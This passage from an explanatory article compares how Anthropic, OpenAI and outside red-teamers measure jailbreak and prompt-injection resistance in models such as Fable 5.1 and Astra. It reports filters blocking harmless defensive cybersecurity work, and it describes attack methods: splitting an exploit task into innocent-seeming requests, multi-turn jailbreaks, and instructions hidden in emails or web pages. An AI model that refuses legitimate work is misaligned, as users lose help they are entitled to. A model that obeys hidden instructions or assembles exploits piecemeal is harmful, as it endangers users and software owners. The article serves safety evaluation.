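Anthropic's card uses the name "Fable 5.1" for two configurations. In the cybersecurity chapter, it means the model with its filters. In the chapter on harmful requests, where Anthropic distinguishes the two versions, it means the model with the claude.ai system prompt but without the additional production safeguards. Results from the harmful requests chapter therefore don't describe the complete product.

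A policy change can also turn a successful attack into permitted use. Fable 5's filters blocked users from looking for vulnerabilities in source code, but Fable 5.1 allows any user to do so. A tester who got help with this would have bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5 but not on Fable 5.1, even if the two answers were identical. MLCommons' shared evaluators avoid some of these problems.

### Harmless requests that get blocked

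Refusal rates for harmless requests can also differ between the model alone and the deployed system. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, tested without filters, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But it expects the filters on Fable 5.1 to block some harmless cybersecurity work, which it accepted in exchange for a wider safety margin. The model's refusal rate alone would therefore understate how often the product blocks legitimate requests.

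To measure the filters' mistakes, Anthropic sampled real cybersecurity traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's filters blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than Opus 5's. On a separate set of harmful examples, Fable 5.1's filters flagged essentially everything. This is limited evidence of robustness, because filters, like models, can recognise a known kind of request and still miss it when someone disguises it. Anthropic does not expect the filters to be perfectly robust.

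Changes in training can reduce both kinds of error, helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, or reduce one while increasing the other. Haiku 5.5 refused more harmful coding requests than Haiku 4.5 and also helped with more of the permitted security requests (98.9%, up from 88.7%), so it was better at telling harmful requests from permitted ones. Anthropic reports that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 5, refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more harmless ones. OpenAI reports improvements on both measures for Astra, including fewer needless warnings and judgmental remarks.

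### Outside testers with the filters on

Anthropic hired companies to attack Fable 5.1 with its safeguards in place, and their tests provide the most direct evidence about a complete product. One of them, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Each task required a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) for a publicly documented vulnerability. The testers never obtained one from Fable 5.1 alone. They also found no universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many tasks).

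Trajectory Labs reported eleven possible bypasses. According to Anthropic, one was help with finding and repairing a flaw, which its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers divided the work into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never revealed the overall aim. Only four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, and only after a second, weaker model had supplied the critical steps. The filters blocked requests that stated the harmful aim.

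These four sessions are hard to express as an attack success rate, because in most of them no single reply from Fable 5.1 answered the forbidden prompt. The harmful result depended on combining permitted answers, so a product can contribute to harm even if every reply is judged "safe". Tests of the model alone would miss this for the same reason.

It is uncertain how much Fable 5.1 contributed. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without it, but does not present this as a finding. Giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same number of hours on its own would test the claim. Anthropic's classification of the eleven cases is also hard for outsiders to check, because publishing the full transcripts could help attackers.

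The 74 hours measure effort, like FAR.AI's estimates of the effort a bypass takes, but an unsuccessful search gives only a lower limit on the effort needed. If testers of this skill found universal jailbreaks at random and at a steady average rate, finding none in 74 hours would still be compatible, at the 95% level, with an average of about one every 25 hours. Real searches are less random because testers learn as they go. An attacker with more time or a different approach might succeed.

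Two other companies got similar results. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 manual and automated prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, a security company, used an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. The attacker extracted useful information for two of the dual-use queries and none of the harmful ones. Because Gray Swan tested only 100 harmful queries, the true success rate on them could be nearly 4%.

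Anthropic also ran its own automated attack on the complete system. The attacker, a language model without safety training, could make 400 calls to the target in each session. It could tell when the filters had blocked it, and could then return to an earlier point and try something else. An automated check in a closed test environment confirmed whether the attack had achieved its goal, which makes it much less likely that a convincing but useless answer was counted as a success. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Because Anthropic had changed some of the tasks and the grader since its previous report, it retested the older models instead of reusing their published scores.

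Anthropic summarises its jailbreak findings by severity, which depends on how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much effort it takes and how easily others could find it. The company has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. The success rate could still be above zero, because many narrow jailbreaks could work without reaching that severity.

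The tests of Fable 5.1 concentrated on cybersecurity, where its filters are especially strict, so they provide little evidence about topics where a product relies mostly on the model's own refusal. A broader kind of test on an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, produced a much higher figure. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, found that jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several turns, according to the trade news site VentureBeat. A long conversation gives an attacker both a different method and more chances, so the increase may not come from context alone. Promptfoo also has an interest in finding weaknesses because it sells such tests.

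### A benchmark that two developers share

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. Anthropic credits the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) as co-creators of the benchmark. Prompt injection is related to jailbreaking, but in prompt injection the model obeys the outsider, and the victim is often the user.

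The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. It was 1.0% for Opus 5.5 and 7.1% for Haiku 5.5, both without Anthropic's extra protections, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The attacks came from earlier contests, so the results measure resistance to known attacks. The companies may have used different editions of the benchmark, but the shared design makes these figures more comparable than the refusal rates.

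Astra did better in OpenAI's internal tests, resisting 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks, counted per query. With a 0.21% failure rate, fifteen independent attempts would have about a 3% chance of at least one success, well below the 8.5% on Gray Swan's benchmark. The results don't contradict each other, since the tests use different attacks and scenarios, but a developer's own test may be easier.

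Anthropic published the attack success rates for Fable 5.1 with and without added safeguards in one prompt injection test. Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios. Without the added safeguards, two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded (0.07%), and the rate was the same with them. The test could hardly have detected a benefit from the safeguards, because so few attempts succeeded without them. The two successes were in different scenarios, so an attacker allowed 200 attempts per scenario succeeded in two of the 14 (14%).

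An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, was much less resistant to repeated attempts. VentureBeat reports that Gray Swan's attacker succeeded against it in coding environments 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

### Real use, shared prompts and old results

None of these tests measures how often ordinary users attempt jailbreaks or how often those attempts succeed. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from real user conversations that its existing models handled badly, so it warns that the error rates do not represent normal use. Estimating a real success rate would require a random sample of attempts, including failed ones.

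Prompts that users share online are a selected sample too. People have more reason to post a prompt that worked than one that didn't, and a post rarely records how many tries it took. A collection of such prompts can document what is circulating, but its success rate in a later test doesn't measure how often jailbreak attempts succeed overall. Developers can read these posts, so popular prompts may be the first to stop working.

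Developers have better data because they can sample their own traffic. Anthropic's study of blocked defensive work did this for harmless requests. This is harder to do for successful jailbreaks, because a disguised request that gets past the filters may also get past the model that labels the sample. The observed rate would then be too low, especially for the best-disguised attacks.

Even accurate results go out of date as developers fix weaknesses. OpenAI tests new models against jailbreaks that worked in earlier rounds, so a published jailbreak may stop working with the next release. Gray Swan's automated attacker succeeded in 58% of its prompt injection attempts on coding tasks against Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5, but in fewer than one in a thousand against Haiku 5.5, released about a year later. Gray Swan had trained the attacker against previous Claude models, which probably made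 the older model look worse by comparison. An attacker trained against Haiku 5.5 might well find new weaknesses.
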